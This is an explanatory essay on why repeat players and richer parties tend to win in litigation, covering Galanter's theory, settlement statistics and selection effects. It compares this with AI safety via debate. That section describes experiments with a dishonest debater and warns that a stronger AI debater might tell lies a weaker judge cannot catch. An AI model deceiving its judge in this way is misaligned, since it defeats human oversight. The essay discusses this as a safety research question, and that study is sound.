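# Repeat players, unequal resources and attrition: who wins in litigation, and in debates between AI systems

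## How a lawsuit and an AI debate are fought

Litigation means pursuing or resisting a claim in court, or under the threat of going to court. In the United States, England and other common-law countries, each side collects its own evidence and makes its own arguments, and a judge or jury chooses between them. The two sides are seldom equal. One may have more money or more experience with that kind of case, and since the 1970s legal scholars have tried to measure how far such differences decide who wins. Their usual prediction, called party capability theory, is that parties with more resources and more litigation experience win more often. AI safety researchers have the same worry about unequal sides in AI debate, a similar contest they have worked on since 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question before a weaker human or AI judge.

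### One claim, from injury to appeal

Suppose a delivery van knocks down a pedestrian, who blames the company that owns the van. The company's liability insurer usually runs the defence, paying the lawyers and deciding what settlement to offer. The pedestrian's real opponent is therefore an organisation that handles such claims every day.

The first exchange often happens before the dispute reaches a court. The insurer's adjuster, an employee who values and negotiates claims, reads the accident report and the medical bills and either makes an offer or refuses to. Waiting costs the insurer little because it keeps the money in the meantime, while the pedestrian has bills to pay and a legal deadline for suing.

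If the talks fail, the pedestrian becomes a plaintiff by filing a complaint, the document that sets out the injury and asks the court for a remedy. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the plaintiff pays a filing fee, which a federal court can waive for someone too poor to pay. Most injury suits go to state courts. A federal court can hear an ordinary one only if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is in dispute, but the stages are much the same in both systems. The defendant generally has 21 days to answer, according to U.S. Courts' guide for journalists. Before answering, it can move to dismiss the case, arguing, for example, that the court has no power over the dispute or that the law recognises no such claim. The motion takes up lawyers' hours on both sides and delays the plaintiff's case.

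The next stage is discovery, when each side can demand documents and sworn answers from the other before trial. It is often the most expensive part of a case that goes far. The federal rule, *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, entitles each party to any relevant information that isn't privileged, as long as the demand is proportional to the needs of the case. Proportionality depends on factors such as the amount at stake, the parties' resources and their relative access to the information. The pedestrian can ask for the van's repair records, and the company can ask for the pedestrian's medical history. Both can hold depositions, where lawyers question a witness under oath with no judge in the room. Each side ordinarily pays to search its own files, so every demand costs the opponent money. Either side can also delay the case by demanding more information,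 or by objecting until the other asks the judge for an order.

After discovery, and sometimes earlier, a party may move for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide without a trial because no factual dispute needs one and the law clearly favours that party. If the judge refuses, the case can go to trial, where the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not. Each side pays for its own experts, such as a doctor who testifies about an injury. The loser can then appeal, which is the last stage described in *How Does a Lawsuit Work?*, a primer by the law firm Stoel Rives. Appeal judges work from the written record and look mainly for legal errors. A defendant who has lost can delay payment by appealing, though courts commonly require a bond as security.

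A lawsuit can take more than a year. In state-court figures from about 2013, the National Center for State Courts' *Assessing the Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts* found that courts disposed of 53% of tort cases (claims for injury and similar wrongs) within a year and 69% within 18 months.

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Marc Galanter's 1974 essay from which most research on party capability descends, described the judge as an umpire who leaves the parties to gather evidence and prove their case on their own initiative and with their own resources. If the pedestrian's lawyer never asks for the repair records, the judge will not look for them. Courts treat the parties as though they had equal money, skill and means of investigation. Galanter argued that when the parties are unequal, the more a court leaves to them, the more it favours the richer and more experienced one. He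 allowed that some courts are less passive than others. A court can also help one side more than the other. He cited a study of Detroit's landlord-tenant court in which judges ordinarily did not explain the available defences to tenants without lawyers, while clerks helped landlords fill in their forms.

### Most disputes end without a judgment

The two sides can settle at any point, including before a suit is filed, while the jury is deliberating or even after the verdict. Usually the defendant pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the claim. The American Bar Association's *Steps in a Trial* notes that a settlement does not usually state that anyone was right or wrong. Judges encourage settlement to spare everyone the expense and delay of a trial.

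Trials have become very rare. U.S. Courts' *Table C-4* lists 407,379 civil cases closed in the federal district courts in the year to September 2025, of which 1,681, or 0.4%, reached trial. In 1990 the share was 4.3%, according to U.S. Courts' *Table 4.10*. "Other personal injury" suits between citizens of different states inflate the recent total, with 162,125 closures, but without them the share is still only about 0.6%. Among motor-vehicle injury suits between citizens of different states, the nearest match to the pedestrian's case, 37 of 5,333 reached trial.

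The other 99% did not all settle. Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, trace the familiar claim that 95% of cases settle to studies that subtracted trials from filings and called the remainder settlements. But the remainder also includes cases that judges dismissed or decided on paper and cases that plaintiffs dropped. Using software trained on 11 million docket entries, they found that the parties themselves had resolved about 57% of federal civil cases, in full or in part. Counts of filed cases also understate settlement, because they leave out every dispute that settled before anyone sued, as Shavell (2026) notes of settlement studies in general.

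New York has a better source for injury claims, because it requires lawyers who work for a share of the winnings to report how each claim ended, including claims that never reached a court. In *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017) obtained the reports on 292,689 claims that lawyers practising in Manhattan and the Bronx filed between 2004 and 2013.

| How the claim ended | All claims | No lawsuit filed | Lawsuit filed |
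|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 84.2% | 76.1% | 91.0% |
| Abandoned | 13.2% | 21.7% | 6.1% |
| Decided by a court | 1.3% | none | 2.4% |
| Unknown | 1.3% | 2.3% | 0.5% |

Almost half of the claims ended before any suit. It is hard to tell whether justice was done in the abandoned ones, because a client may give up a claim that was bad from the start or a good one that had become too much trouble, and the reports do not separate the two. Most of the research on winning and losing relies on judgments, but only about one claim in 77 ended in one.

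### Who pays the lawyers

Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. If a claim is worth $10,000 and takes $8,000 of a lawyer's time, a plaintiff who pays by the hour and is certain to win keeps $2,000. Claims of this size are not unusual, since the median settlement in the New York data was $12,000.

The English rule makes the loser pay the winner's reasonable legal costs too. The plaintiff with the certain claim now keeps most of the $10,000, but usually not all of it, because the court lets the winner recover somewhat less than the full bill. A plaintiff with a merely good claim faces a worse gamble than before, since losing means paying both sides' bills. A large company can take that gamble many times and let the results average out, but a family with one claim and some savings cannot. Nearly every Western democracy follows some version of the rule. England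 softened it for injury claims in April 2013. An injury claimant who loses outright now generally owes the defendant nothing, unless the claim was dishonest or an abuse of the court's process.

American injury lawyers mostly work for a contingency fee, which is a share of what the client recovers, so they collect nothing if the client recovers nothing. This shifts risk from a client with one case to lawyers with many. In New York the share is nearly always one third of what remains after expenses. Helland and colleagues reproduce one report in which a claim settled for $975,000. Expenses took about $20,000, three law firms divided about $318,000, and about $637,000 was left for the client, part of which went to repay a workers' compensation fund and a company that had lent the client money during the case. If the claim had failed, the lawyers would have lost their time and the expenses.

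Galanter credited the contingent fee with giving injury victims "free entry" to the courts, and later evidence mostly supports him. Helland and Klerman (2024), in *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice*, found that people in New York City's poorer districts make injury claims at a higher rate than people in its wealthier ones, in part because they are injured more often. For large claims the rates are about equal. But the fee is a share of the money recovered, so it does nothing for a tenant facing eviction and little for a claimant whose loss is small. It also limits how much work a claimant's lawyer will do on a case, whereas the insurer's lawyers are paid whether or not the case settles early. Galanter cited Rosenthal's study of injury lawyers, which found that on all but the largest claims a lawyer loses money by preparing thoroughly instead of settling early.

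### Repeat players, one-shotters and the merits

Galanter's main idea was to sort parties by how often they go to court. One-shotters rarely do, and his examples are a spouse in a divorce, a person claiming for a car accident and the accused in a criminal trial. Insurance companies, prosecutors and finance companies are repeat players. In his stricter definition, which later sections use, a repeat player has litigated often and expects to again, has little at stake in any one case, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interest. A one-shotter cannot handle its claim as routine, because the claim is either too large for its means, like the pedestrian's, or too small for the cost of enforcing it, like that of a shopper whom a grocer has cheated on weight.

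Galanter meant these as the two ends of a scale. A professional criminal falls between them, and so does a taxpayer, who will have another tax bill next year but may be able to afford only one fight over it. An insurer that settles every claim is still a repeat player, even though it never goes to court. Galanter derived a list of advantages from the repeat player's position, including the chance to write the contract before any dispute arises.

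It is easy to confuse wealth, experience and the merits (the strength of a party's case on the law and the true facts). Wealth and experience often coincide, but Galanter insisted that they are different. His example of experience without wealth was the homeless alcoholic whom the police arrest repeatedly. He is the most common repeat player of all, but he gains almost nothing from knowing the courtroom. A rich man on trial for the first time has wealth without experience.

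The merits are harder to separate, because nobody observes them directly. Suppose the insurer defeats seven out of every ten claims that go to judgment. It may have outspent the claimants, or its lawyers may have known from hundreds of earlier trials which medical expert a jury would believe. Or seven of the ten claimants may have stepped into the road without looking. It is just as hard to tell why a bank that sues borrowers nearly always wins, since most of the borrowers presumably do owe the money. The win rate is the same under each explanation, but the court has done what people want from it only if the merits explain the result.

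### Debate between AI systems

People train AI systems partly by judging their answers, which stops working when the answers are too hard for people to judge. AI debate began as a response to this problem, when Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that a second system look for the flaws. Both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks as the winner the one that said the most useful true things. Training rewards winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this one line of argument to its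 end, even though they could not have listed every consideration beforehand.

The judge is weaker than the debaters by design, so the scheme rests on the hope that Irving and colleagues are right in their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. Irving and colleagues support the claim with a mathematical argument about ideal players, but say that experiments are needed to test whether it holds in any real setting. They also find courts a useful analogy, because experts there explain things to a judge or jury who lack their knowledge. But a lawyer must argue the client's side, whereas both AI debaters are free to choose their answers and may even agree. In experiments, however, researchers often assign an honest debater to argue for the correct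 answer and a dishonest debater to argue for an incorrect one.

The proposal also assumes that the debaters are about equally strong. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways that the other cannot refute. Their remedy is to make a system debate a copy of itself. A pedestrian suing an insured company has no equivalent remedy. Using copies also leaves open what happens when one copy has more compute (the amount of computation a system may use to prepare its arguments). Lawyers and AI researchers therefore both need to ask whether the result still follows the merits when the two sides are unequal.

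## The view that repeat players win by structure

Galanter argued that a court can treat both sides in a lawsuit alike and still favour one of them. He assumed that judges apply the rules impartially, and asked what happens when one party goes to court often and the other rarely does. He called his conclusions speculative and drew them largely from other scholars' field studies.

Galanter (1999), in *Farther Along*, recalls writing the core of the essay in 1970, when many American reformers hoped that dedicated lawyers and sympathetic judges would remake society. His argument went against that hope. He had spent years studying Indian law, where ambitious reforms, such as the national statute against untouchability, had turned out largely symbolic. A dozen or so law reviews rejected the essay, and Galanter finally published it in a journal he edited. One of the editors who rejected it objected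 that poorer people were turning to the courts more and more. In the 1980s that editor, who had forgotten the rejection, told Galanter that he assigned the essay to his students every year. By 1999 scholars had cited it more often than any other work on law and society, according to Silbey (1999), in *From the Editor*.

### Before the dispute and at the bargaining table

Galanter listed nine advantages, and the earliest arises before any dispute. A landlord who has seen hundreds of tenants leave knows what they argue about, and writes the lease with those arguments in mind. The landlord also takes a deposit, so if they quarrel, the tenant has to sue and the landlord can wait. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, give another example, the arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The company buries the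 clause in a standard contract and picks the arbitrator and the procedure. The value of being a repeat player depends a good deal on the kind of case, however. The van's insurer lacks this advantage against the pedestrian because they had no contract before the accident.

Expertise matters in nearly all of them. Galanter relied heavily on Stewart Macaulay's 1966 study of car manufacturers and their dealers, who could sue under a statute called the Good Faith Act when a manufacturer cancelled their franchise. Most dealers' lawyers had never argued such a case. The manufacturer's lawyers handled one after another, so they could reuse and improve the same brief, and could even change how the company kept records to prepare for the next suit. Each new case therefore cost the manufacturer less to prepare. An insurer saves money in a similar way by leaving routine claims to adjusters instead of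 lawyers.

Regular litigants also get to know the court's staff. Of the nine advantages, this one comes closest to bias, even when it is innocent. Galanter quotes Herbert Jacob's description of a court where creditors came to claim part of their debtors' wages. The clerk scheduled the cases so that one or two of the heavy users appeared each day, which evened out the office's work and saved the creditors trips. Jacob saw no other favours, but he noticed that the clerk listened more readily to the familiar creditor than to the unfamiliar debtor. The US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, had a similar advantage. The office had earned the justices' trust by holding back weak appeals and writing dependable briefs.

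In settlement talks, a repeat player's reputation makes its threats believable. An insurer that says it never pays more than $20,000 for a certain injury has a reason to keep its word, because if it gives in once, other claimants will ask for more. A pedestrian who swears to refuse anything under $50,000 is less believable, because the adjuster knows the pedestrian has no later cases to protect.

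The repeat player can also play the odds. If a claim has an even chance of winning $200,000 or nothing, an insurer facing a thousand such claims will pay out about $100 million, leaving legal costs aside, whether it settles each for $100,000 or fights them all. The pedestrian, with a single claim and medical bills to pay, may sensibly take $60,000. Galanter cited studies showing that car insurers overpaid small claims and underpaid large ones, as this reasoning predicts. Fighting a small claim costs the insurer more than paying it, while a person with a large claim gives up part of its value to avoid delay and risk. But wealth alone could explain why large claims were underpaid, since a rich pedestrian could also afford the gamble.

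### Playing for rules

Repeat players also have a reason to care about what the law will be in future. They can influence it by lobbying, and Galanter thought they were well placed to do so because they know the subject and are few enough to organise easily. They can also influence it through lawsuits. In common-law countries the decisions of higher courts bind or guide later judges, so a case can be worth far more to a repeat player than the sum in dispute. One-shotters, such as parents fighting over custody of their only child or a convict facing execution (two of Galanter's examples), have little use for a better rule in later cases.

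An invented example shows how this can bias the law. A company lets thousands of flats, and its lease makes any tenant who leaves early forfeit a $2,000 deposit. No appeal court has decided whether the clause is lawful. About 200 tenants a year dispute it, and the company refunds half of them, at a cost of $200,000. If an appeal court upholds the clause, the company will refund none of them and save $200,000 a year. If the court strikes the clause down, the company will refund all 200 and pay an extra $200,000 a year. Each appeal costs the company $40,000 in legal fees.

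Three tenants now have cases that could go to appeal, and the first appeal ruling will settle the question for everyone else. Two lost at trial and want to appeal. The third won, so the company decides whether to appeal that case.

| Why the tenant left | Company's chance of winning the appeal | Value of the appeal to the company in the first year | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heating failed in January | 20% | −$160,000 | Pays the tenant $10,000 to drop it |
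| A job in another city | 50% | −$40,000 | Pays the tenant $10,000 to drop it |
| A nicer flat, after secretly subletting this one | 80% | +$80,000 | Appeals |

The third column shows the average of the two possible rulings, weighted by their chances, minus the legal fees. In the subletting case, an 80% chance of saving $200,000 and a 20% chance of losing $200,000 average to a gain of $120,000, and subtracting $40,000 in fees leaves $80,000. The $2,000 deposit is too small to matter.

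The company has spent $60,000 on a dispute over three deposits worth $6,000 in total. Although that looks foolish in any single case, it has given the company an 80% chance of getting the rule it wants, compared with 50% if the court had heard one of the three cases at random. The first two tenants were also right to take the $10,000, since even a certain victory on appeal would have brought them only $2,000 each. The harm falls on next year's tenants, who had no say. The judges have done nothing wrong, and would probably have ruled for the tenant with the broken heating if that case had come before them.

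Macaulay's car manufacturers did much the same. They could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000, and had reason to, because they wanted court rulings to guide their staff's future dealings with dealers. They could settle when the facts favoured the dealer and fight when they didn't, and most dealers preferred money to precedents. As a result, the manufacturers won a run of favourable rulings. The Solicitor General was also selective, approving Supreme Court appeals in only a tenth of the cases the government lost and could appeal, while its opponents appealed in nearly half of theirs.

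Galanter qualified this argument. It works only if settlements do not affect later cases, and he had heard that in car accident claims they served as a kind of precedent. Few lawsuits are about what the rule should be. Large organisations also act through employees who have their own worries. H. Laurence Ross found that insurers fought some large claims they should have settled, because settling would have endangered someone's career. Galanter also did not think that the parties' strategies were the main influence on the law, which depends on legal tradition and judges' views as well. He claimed only that repeat players have a better chance of bringing promising cases before judges and keeping unpromising ones away.

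Albiston (1999), in *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, looked for a bias toward repeat players in court opinions on the Family and Medical Leave Act, a 1993 federal statute that gives many American workers a right to unpaid leave. When a worker gets what they want, the dispute often leaves no court opinion, so the opinions that define the right come disproportionately from disputes in which the worker did not get what they wanted. Albiston calls this "the paradox of losing by winning." Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, found the mechanism important but doubted that it was specific to repeat players. Nobody knew whether employers chose strategically when to ask for summary judgment or asked every time. If they always asked, the benefit would go to defendants in general, even those in court for the first time. The judges' political leanings might also explain the pattern.

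In *Losers' Rules*, Gertner (2012), a former federal judge, applied Galanter's argument to employment discrimination, where employers have every incentive to settle strong claims and litigate weak ones. A review of Gertner's work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes another reason employers' victories fill the law reports, one that requires no strategy. Courts encourage judges to write opinions only when they must, and a ruling that ends a claim requires a written explanation, whereas one that lets the claim continue often does not.

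So precedent could plausibly tilt in at least two ways without a biased judge, but the size of the effect is unknown. Lempert saw little reason to think that clever litigation was an important reason the law favored business, and he expected spending on lobbyists to achieve far more than spending on litigators.

The last two advantages Galanter lists concern what happens after a rule is made. Many rules have little effect on daily life, and repeat players are better at guessing which ones will matter. They can concede the rules that won't and concentrate on those that will. They can also pay to have a useful rule enforced. One-shotters often cannot pay to enforce even a judgment in their own favour. In one survey of two small claims courts in Manhattan, only half of the individuals who had won a judgment collected it.

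### Who sues whom

Besides listing the advantages of repeat players, Galanter's essay sorts lawsuits by which kind of party brings them and which kind defends, and his argument leads to a different prediction for each combination. Most summaries of the essay cover only the list.

| | Against a one-shotter | Against a repeat player |
|---|---|---|
| **A one-shotter sues** | Spouse against spouse, neighbour against neighbour, relatives over an inheritance | Injury victim against insurer, tenant against landlord, cancelled dealer against car manufacturer |
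| **A repeat player sues** | Finance company against debtor, landlord against tenant, prosecutor against accused | Union against company, regulator against regulated firm, developer against suburb |

In most litigation, a repeat player sues a one-shotter. Galanter cited a sample of 7,900 civil cases from three cities, in which businesses and government bodies were the plaintiffs in almost six out of ten. Courts often process such cases in bulk, with little attention to individual debtors or tenants. One-shotters rarely sue repeat players except over injuries, where the contingent fee makes a claim affordable. Otherwise they tend to sue an organisation only when their relationship with it is already over, as a dismissed employee does.

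Two one-shotters often fight over something they cannot divide, like a child. Neither cares much about the state of the law, and few appeal. Two repeat players usually avoid court because they expect to do business again and have cheaper ways than a lawsuit to punish each other. Galanter allowed for exceptions. A firm cannot walk away from the government as it would from a bad supplier, campaigning organisations may refuse to compromise on a principle, and two large companies that meet only once have no future dealings to protect. When repeat players do go to court, both sides can pay to develop the law, so he expected it to grow quickly in these cases.

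Epp (1999), in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, discusses why large Russian businesses took many of their contract disputes with similar businesses to court after the Soviet collapse. This seemed not to fit the theory, but Epp doesn't think it damages the theory much, because the economic upheaval had destroyed the expectation of future dealings that normally keeps such firms out of court.

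### What courts and lawyers add

Galanter thinks the parties' own advantages would matter less in a different kind of court. American courts leave the parties to build their own cases, and they have far more claims than they can try. The resulting delays raise the cost of keeping a claim alive, and the backlog makes judges and clerks keen on settlements. All this helps whoever already holds the money or property, which is usually the repeat player. An accused person out on bail is an exception and can benefit from delay, since the prosecution's case may weaken with time. The wait also isn't always the same for everyone. One court Galanter mentions kept its commercial cases up to date and let the entire backlog fall on injury claims awaiting a jury.

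A judge may see the imbalance and still feel unable to correct it. Grossman and colleagues quote Richard Posner, a federal appeal judge who cited Galanter's essay in a 1995 discrimination case, *Russell v. Acme-Evans*. The employee had lost at summary judgment for lack of evidence. Posner wrote that the court had no basis for being confident that the employer had not discriminated, and that the employee might have been unable to afford more evidence. An hourly worker's claim is rarely worth a large investment, while an employer has reason to spend heavily to discourage other suits. But Posner thought the court could not help the employee without taking away the employer's procedural rights under the law. He also thought courts needed those rights to tell real cases of discrimination from spurious ones.

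Galanter thought that hiring a lawyer only partly cancels the repeat player's advantage, even though lawyers themselves go to court repeatedly. A specialist in injury claims brings expertise, a reputation among insurers and some acquaintance with the clerks. But a tenant's lawyer usually arrives after the tenant has signed the lease, and cannot rewrite it. And a lawyer may not treat a hundred clients as one repeat player. An insurer's lawyer can advise giving up one case to protect the rest, but professional ethics forbid a claimant's lawyer from pressing one client to drop a case to spare the others a bad precedent. The lawyer's loyalty may also be divided, because the client will probably never come back, while the lawyer will deal with the same court and insurers for years.

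Lempert thought that Galanter had underrated such lawyers. This criticism is a little harsh, since Galanter's essay has a whole section about them, but the two did disagree about how much these lawyers make the contest more equal.

### Why better rules would not be enough

Galanter considered four kinds of reform: fairer rules, more and better-equipped courts, more legal services for people who cannot afford them, and organising one-shotters into groups. He expected least from changing the rules alone. Courts have few means of checking whether anyone obeys their rulings, and a defendant who loses can often adopt a slightly different policy with the same effect. One-shotters may not know that the law has changed. After Detroit tenants gained new defences against eviction, including one based on the landlord's failures, tenants raised these defences in only 3% of cases, and landlords still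 got everything they asked for in 97%. The researchers believed that many of the tenants had a valid defence.

He thought that good rules were fairly plentiful, but that the "have-nots" lacked anyone who could follow a long-term strategy on their behalf. In the invented example, a tenants' union could have backed the tenant with the broken heating through the appeal, because a favourable ruling would be worth $200,000 a year to tenants as a group. A lawyer at a New York antipoverty programme had made a similar point about welfare claims. The welfare department could buy off one claimant without changing its policy, but buying off a thousand would in effect change it.

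The NAACP, the American civil rights group, had already made itself a repeat player in its campaign against covenants that kept Black families out of white neighbourhoods. It chose clients whose cases would advance the campaign, much as a company chooses which cases to appeal. Reform groups usually look for cases they can win, but Depoorter (2016) argues in *The Upside of Losing* that a defeat can also help them by showing the public how harshly the existing law treats someone and provoking a backlash.

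The class action, which joins many people's claims in a single suit, reduces the repeat player's advantage. A company worth $1 billion need not worry much about any one customer's complaint. If millions of customers sue together for $2 billion, it can no longer accept an occasional loss, because one defeat could destroy it. Galanter observed that this puts the company in the one-shotter's position and gives the customers many of a repeat player's advantages without the expense of setting up an organisation. He took the fierce opposition to class actions as evidence that they posed a threat. A California official, defending the governor's veto of a legal aid programme for the rural poor, complained that the programme had given its clients economic leverage "equal to that of a large corporation."

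Organising also has limits. Large, scattered groups are hard to bring together, and some people, such as shoplifters, are unlikely to form a public association. A new organisation can also become the stronger party in a dispute with one of its own members, such as when a worker has a grievance against the union. Galanter predicted that once both sides are organised and expect to keep dealing with each other, they will often use private arrangements instead of the courts.

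### What Galanter did not claim, and how others read him

Grossman and colleagues complain that people often misread Galanter's essay as saying the rich always win. Galanter said repeat players have a better position, which tends to coincide with wealth and power and to reinforce them, but he did not say they win every case. A homeless man whom the police keep arresting, for example, has too little money to bargain or plan ahead.

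A one-shotter can sometimes be the more dangerous opponent, because someone who will never meet the other side again need not fear revenge. If they can do real damage and seem angry enough to ignore the harm to themselves, the other side may pay to be rid of them. A company with a reputation for sensible dealing would find it hard to keep seeming that reckless. Prisoners challenging their convictions have unlimited free time and nothing further to lose, so there may be no offer that would make them stop.

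Epp finds two themes in the essay: why the "haves" come out ahead, and how the "have-nots" can organise to narrow the gap. He thinks later research supports both. For the second, he points to studies of lawyers who won a right to housing for homeless families in some American states, and of the federal legal services programme, without which poverty issues would not have reached the Supreme Court's agenda. But large employers adapted by setting up internal procedures for discrimination complaints, with mediators drawn almost entirely from management. Epp notes that Galanter had predicted this move to private systems where the parties have a continuing relationship.

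Looking back after 25 years, Galanter described a long campaign against the devices that had given one-shotters some strength, including the contingent fee, class actions and legal aid. Individuals' share of spending on American legal services fell from 55% in 1967 to 40% in 1992, while businesses' share rose from 39% to 51%. Galanter said that if he were writing the essay again, he would pay more attention to how many litigants are organisations.

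Lempert raised the most serious doubt, which is whether repeat play explains repeat players' success at all. Most repeat players are also rich or powerful, so they might win because of their money. Experience alone plainly does not help criminal defendants, since those with earlier convictions face longer sentences and, at trial, more suspicious juries. Lempert guessed that repeat play matters mainly in combination with wealth and power. To find out, researchers would have to compare litigants who differ in experience but are otherwise equally strong. Most of the studies he reviewed had compared the strong with the weak.

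## The view that win rates reflect which cases are fought

Lempert wanted to compare litigants who differ only in experience. Even that comparison can mislead if it relies on court judgments, because the parties help decide which disputes reach judgment. Judged cases are therefore not a random sample of all disputes, and scholars call the resulting distortion the selection effect. A company that wins most of its trials may have better lawyers, or it may have settled the cases it would have lost.

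The idea comes mainly from Priest and Klein (1984), *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. By 2024 the paper was the 47th most cited legal article, according to Klerman and Lee (2025), *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. It is best known for predicting that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about half of the cases that go to trial, whatever the law is.

### Why close cases reach trial

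Priest and Klein assume that the law sets an exact threshold for liability, that the court always applies it correctly, and that only the parties are uncertain. Suppose that in the pedestrian's case the company is liable if the van was going faster than 30 mph, and otherwise owes nothing. The pedestrian's lawyer and the insurer each estimate the speed from skid marks and witnesses, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 3 mph. Each then uses that estimate to work out the pedestrian's chance of winning.

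If the lawyer estimates the speed at exactly 30 mph and the insurer estimates it at 27 mph, the lawyer will put the pedestrian's chance of winning at 50% and the insurer will put it at 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If their estimates are 24 and 21 mph, they still differ by 3 mph, but the lawyer will put the chance at 2.2% and the insurer at 0.1%, so both will expect the pedestrian to lose.

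The case goes to trial if the least the pedestrian would accept is more than the most the insurer would pay. Say the claim is worth $100,000 and a trial costs each side $15,000 more than a settlement. With estimates of 30 and 27 mph, the pedestrian expects $50,000 from a trial, minus $15,000, and so refuses anything below $35,000. The insurer expects to pay $16,000 plus $15,000, and so refuses anything above $31,000. They cannot agree. With estimates of 24 and 21 mph, the claim is not worth the cost of trying it, but the insurer would still pay up to $15,100 to avoid a trial, so the two settle for something small. In general, a trial happens when

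P − D > (C − S) / J

where P and D are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance, C is both sides' total cost of a trial, S is their total cost of settling, and J is the sum in dispute. Here the right-hand side is 30%. The pedestrian has to be more optimistic than the insurer by over 30 percentage points, which is unlikely unless the van's speed was close to the line.

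Trials therefore come mostly from accidents in which the van was going close to 30 mph. If that range of speeds is narrow, it contains about as many vans just above 30 as just below, even if most of the vans in all the accidents were doing 20. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the range narrows and the plaintiffs' win rate gets closer to half.

Suppose the legislature then lowers the line to 20 mph. Pedestrians are much better off, but insurers settle the claims that have become clear, so the cases that go to trial involve speeds near 20 mph, and pedestrians still win about half of them. Priest and Klein concluded that nobody could tell from a win rate whether the law favoured plaintiffs or most claims were good.

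The same reasoning makes it hard to rule out an advantage from resources. Suppose the insurer's lawyers are so good that they win every case up to 35 mph, and both sides know it. The cases that go to trial will now be those around 35 mph, and the insurer will win only half of them. Its lawyers have saved it a great deal of money, but only in the settlements. So a party's win rate at trial, whether it is 50% or much higher, doesn't prove whether the party has an advantage in court.

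### Unequal stakes and unequal knowledge

The 50% prediction requires both sides to have the same amount at stake. Suppose losing would cost the insurer another $100,000 in later claims, on top of the $100,000 it would owe the pedestrian. With the original estimates of 30 and 27 mph, the insurer would pay up to $47,000 to settle, which is more than the pedestrian's minimum of $35,000, so the case settles. The insurer will fight this pedestrian only if it thinks the pedestrian's chance of winning is below 10%. Because the insurer takes only its safest cases to trial, it wins more than half of them. If plaintiffs have more at stake, they win more than half.

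Galanter's repeat players are in the insurer's position whenever a ruling will affect their later cases. On this theory, they should win most of their trials even if their lawyers are no better than anyone else's. But the evidence for this effect is thin. Klerman and Lee cite a study by Kessler and colleagues in which plaintiffs' win rate was only 3.8% lower where defendants had more at stake, and the result was of borderline statistical significance.

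Priest and Klein also assume that neither side minds risk. Galanter's one-shotter does, and may settle for $60,000 rather than take an even chance of winning $200,000, which is worth $100,000 on average. The $40,000 loss isn't counted in verdicts because the case settled.

Priest and Klein supported their claims with graphs and simulations, and a full proof came 32 years later. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved that for almost any mix of disputes, the win rate approaches 50% as the errors in the parties' estimates approach zero. When the estimates are less accurate, selection brings the win rate closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial, but only for some mixes of disputes. People often take the theory to mean that this always happens.

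Trials also disappear as the errors shrink, so real trials always happen short of the limit. Priest and Klein thought American courts were very close to it because they counted every case that did not reach trial as settled. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds, and in other countries it is often 20% or less. With fewer settlements, a wider range of cases is tried than Priest and Klein supposed, so changes in the law or in the quality of claims should have some effect on the win rate. Siegelman and Donohue tested this on employment discrimination suits, reasoning that dismissed workers sue over weaker claims in a recession because they cannot find new jobs. Plaintiffs' win rate did fall in recessions.

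More basically, which cases reach trial depends on what each side knows. Suppose the company's vans carry speed recorders, and pedestrians cannot see the data before a trial. Each pedestrian demands $60,000. The company pays if the van was speeding and refuses if it wasn't, so pedestrians lose nearly all the trials. Keith Hylton showed that in models of this kind, the better-informed side generally wins more often. Steven Shavell proved that plaintiffs could win any share of trials, depending on the mix of disputes. The better-informed side is often a repeat player, such as an employer with its personnel files. But it can also be a one-shotter, since a person accused of a crime usually knows whether they did it.

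Direct evidence of selection is rare because settled cases leave little information behind. The best comes from Studdert and Mello, who had experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, both settled and tried. Claims in which the doctor had made an error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims without an error. Malpractice defendants therefore do well at trial partly because they settle more of the claims that involve an error. For injury claims in New York City, by contrast, Helland, Klerman and Lee found that settlements and trial awards had almost the same average and spread when a lost trial counted as zero, which suggests little or no selection.

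The 50% prediction has a mixed record. Nearly all studies find a different win rate at trial. But Waldfogel (1995), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, found that plaintiffs won close to half where trials were rare and that win rates varied widely where trials were common, much as the theory implies. Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Disputes*, fitted the full model, including unequal stakes, to six types of case, and the model matched four. Selection is clearly common, but nobody can assume in advance how strong it is or which side's win rate it raises.

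### How settling raises a win rate

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A company has 100 customer disputes, with $10,000 at stake in each. It would win 60 of them with probability 0.8 and the other 40 with probability 0.2. If all 100 went to trial, it would win 48 of the strong cases and 8 of the weak ones on average, or 56%. If it settled the 40 weak cases and tried the other 60, it would win 48 of them on average, or 80%, even though judges treated it no differently.

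| What happens to the 40 weak cases | Company's win rate at trial | Total the company pays customers |
|---|---|---|
| They go to trial | 56% | $440,000 |
| The company settles them for $8,000 each | 80% | $440,000 |
| The company settles them for $4,000 each | 80% | $280,000 |
| The customers give up | 80% | $120,000 |

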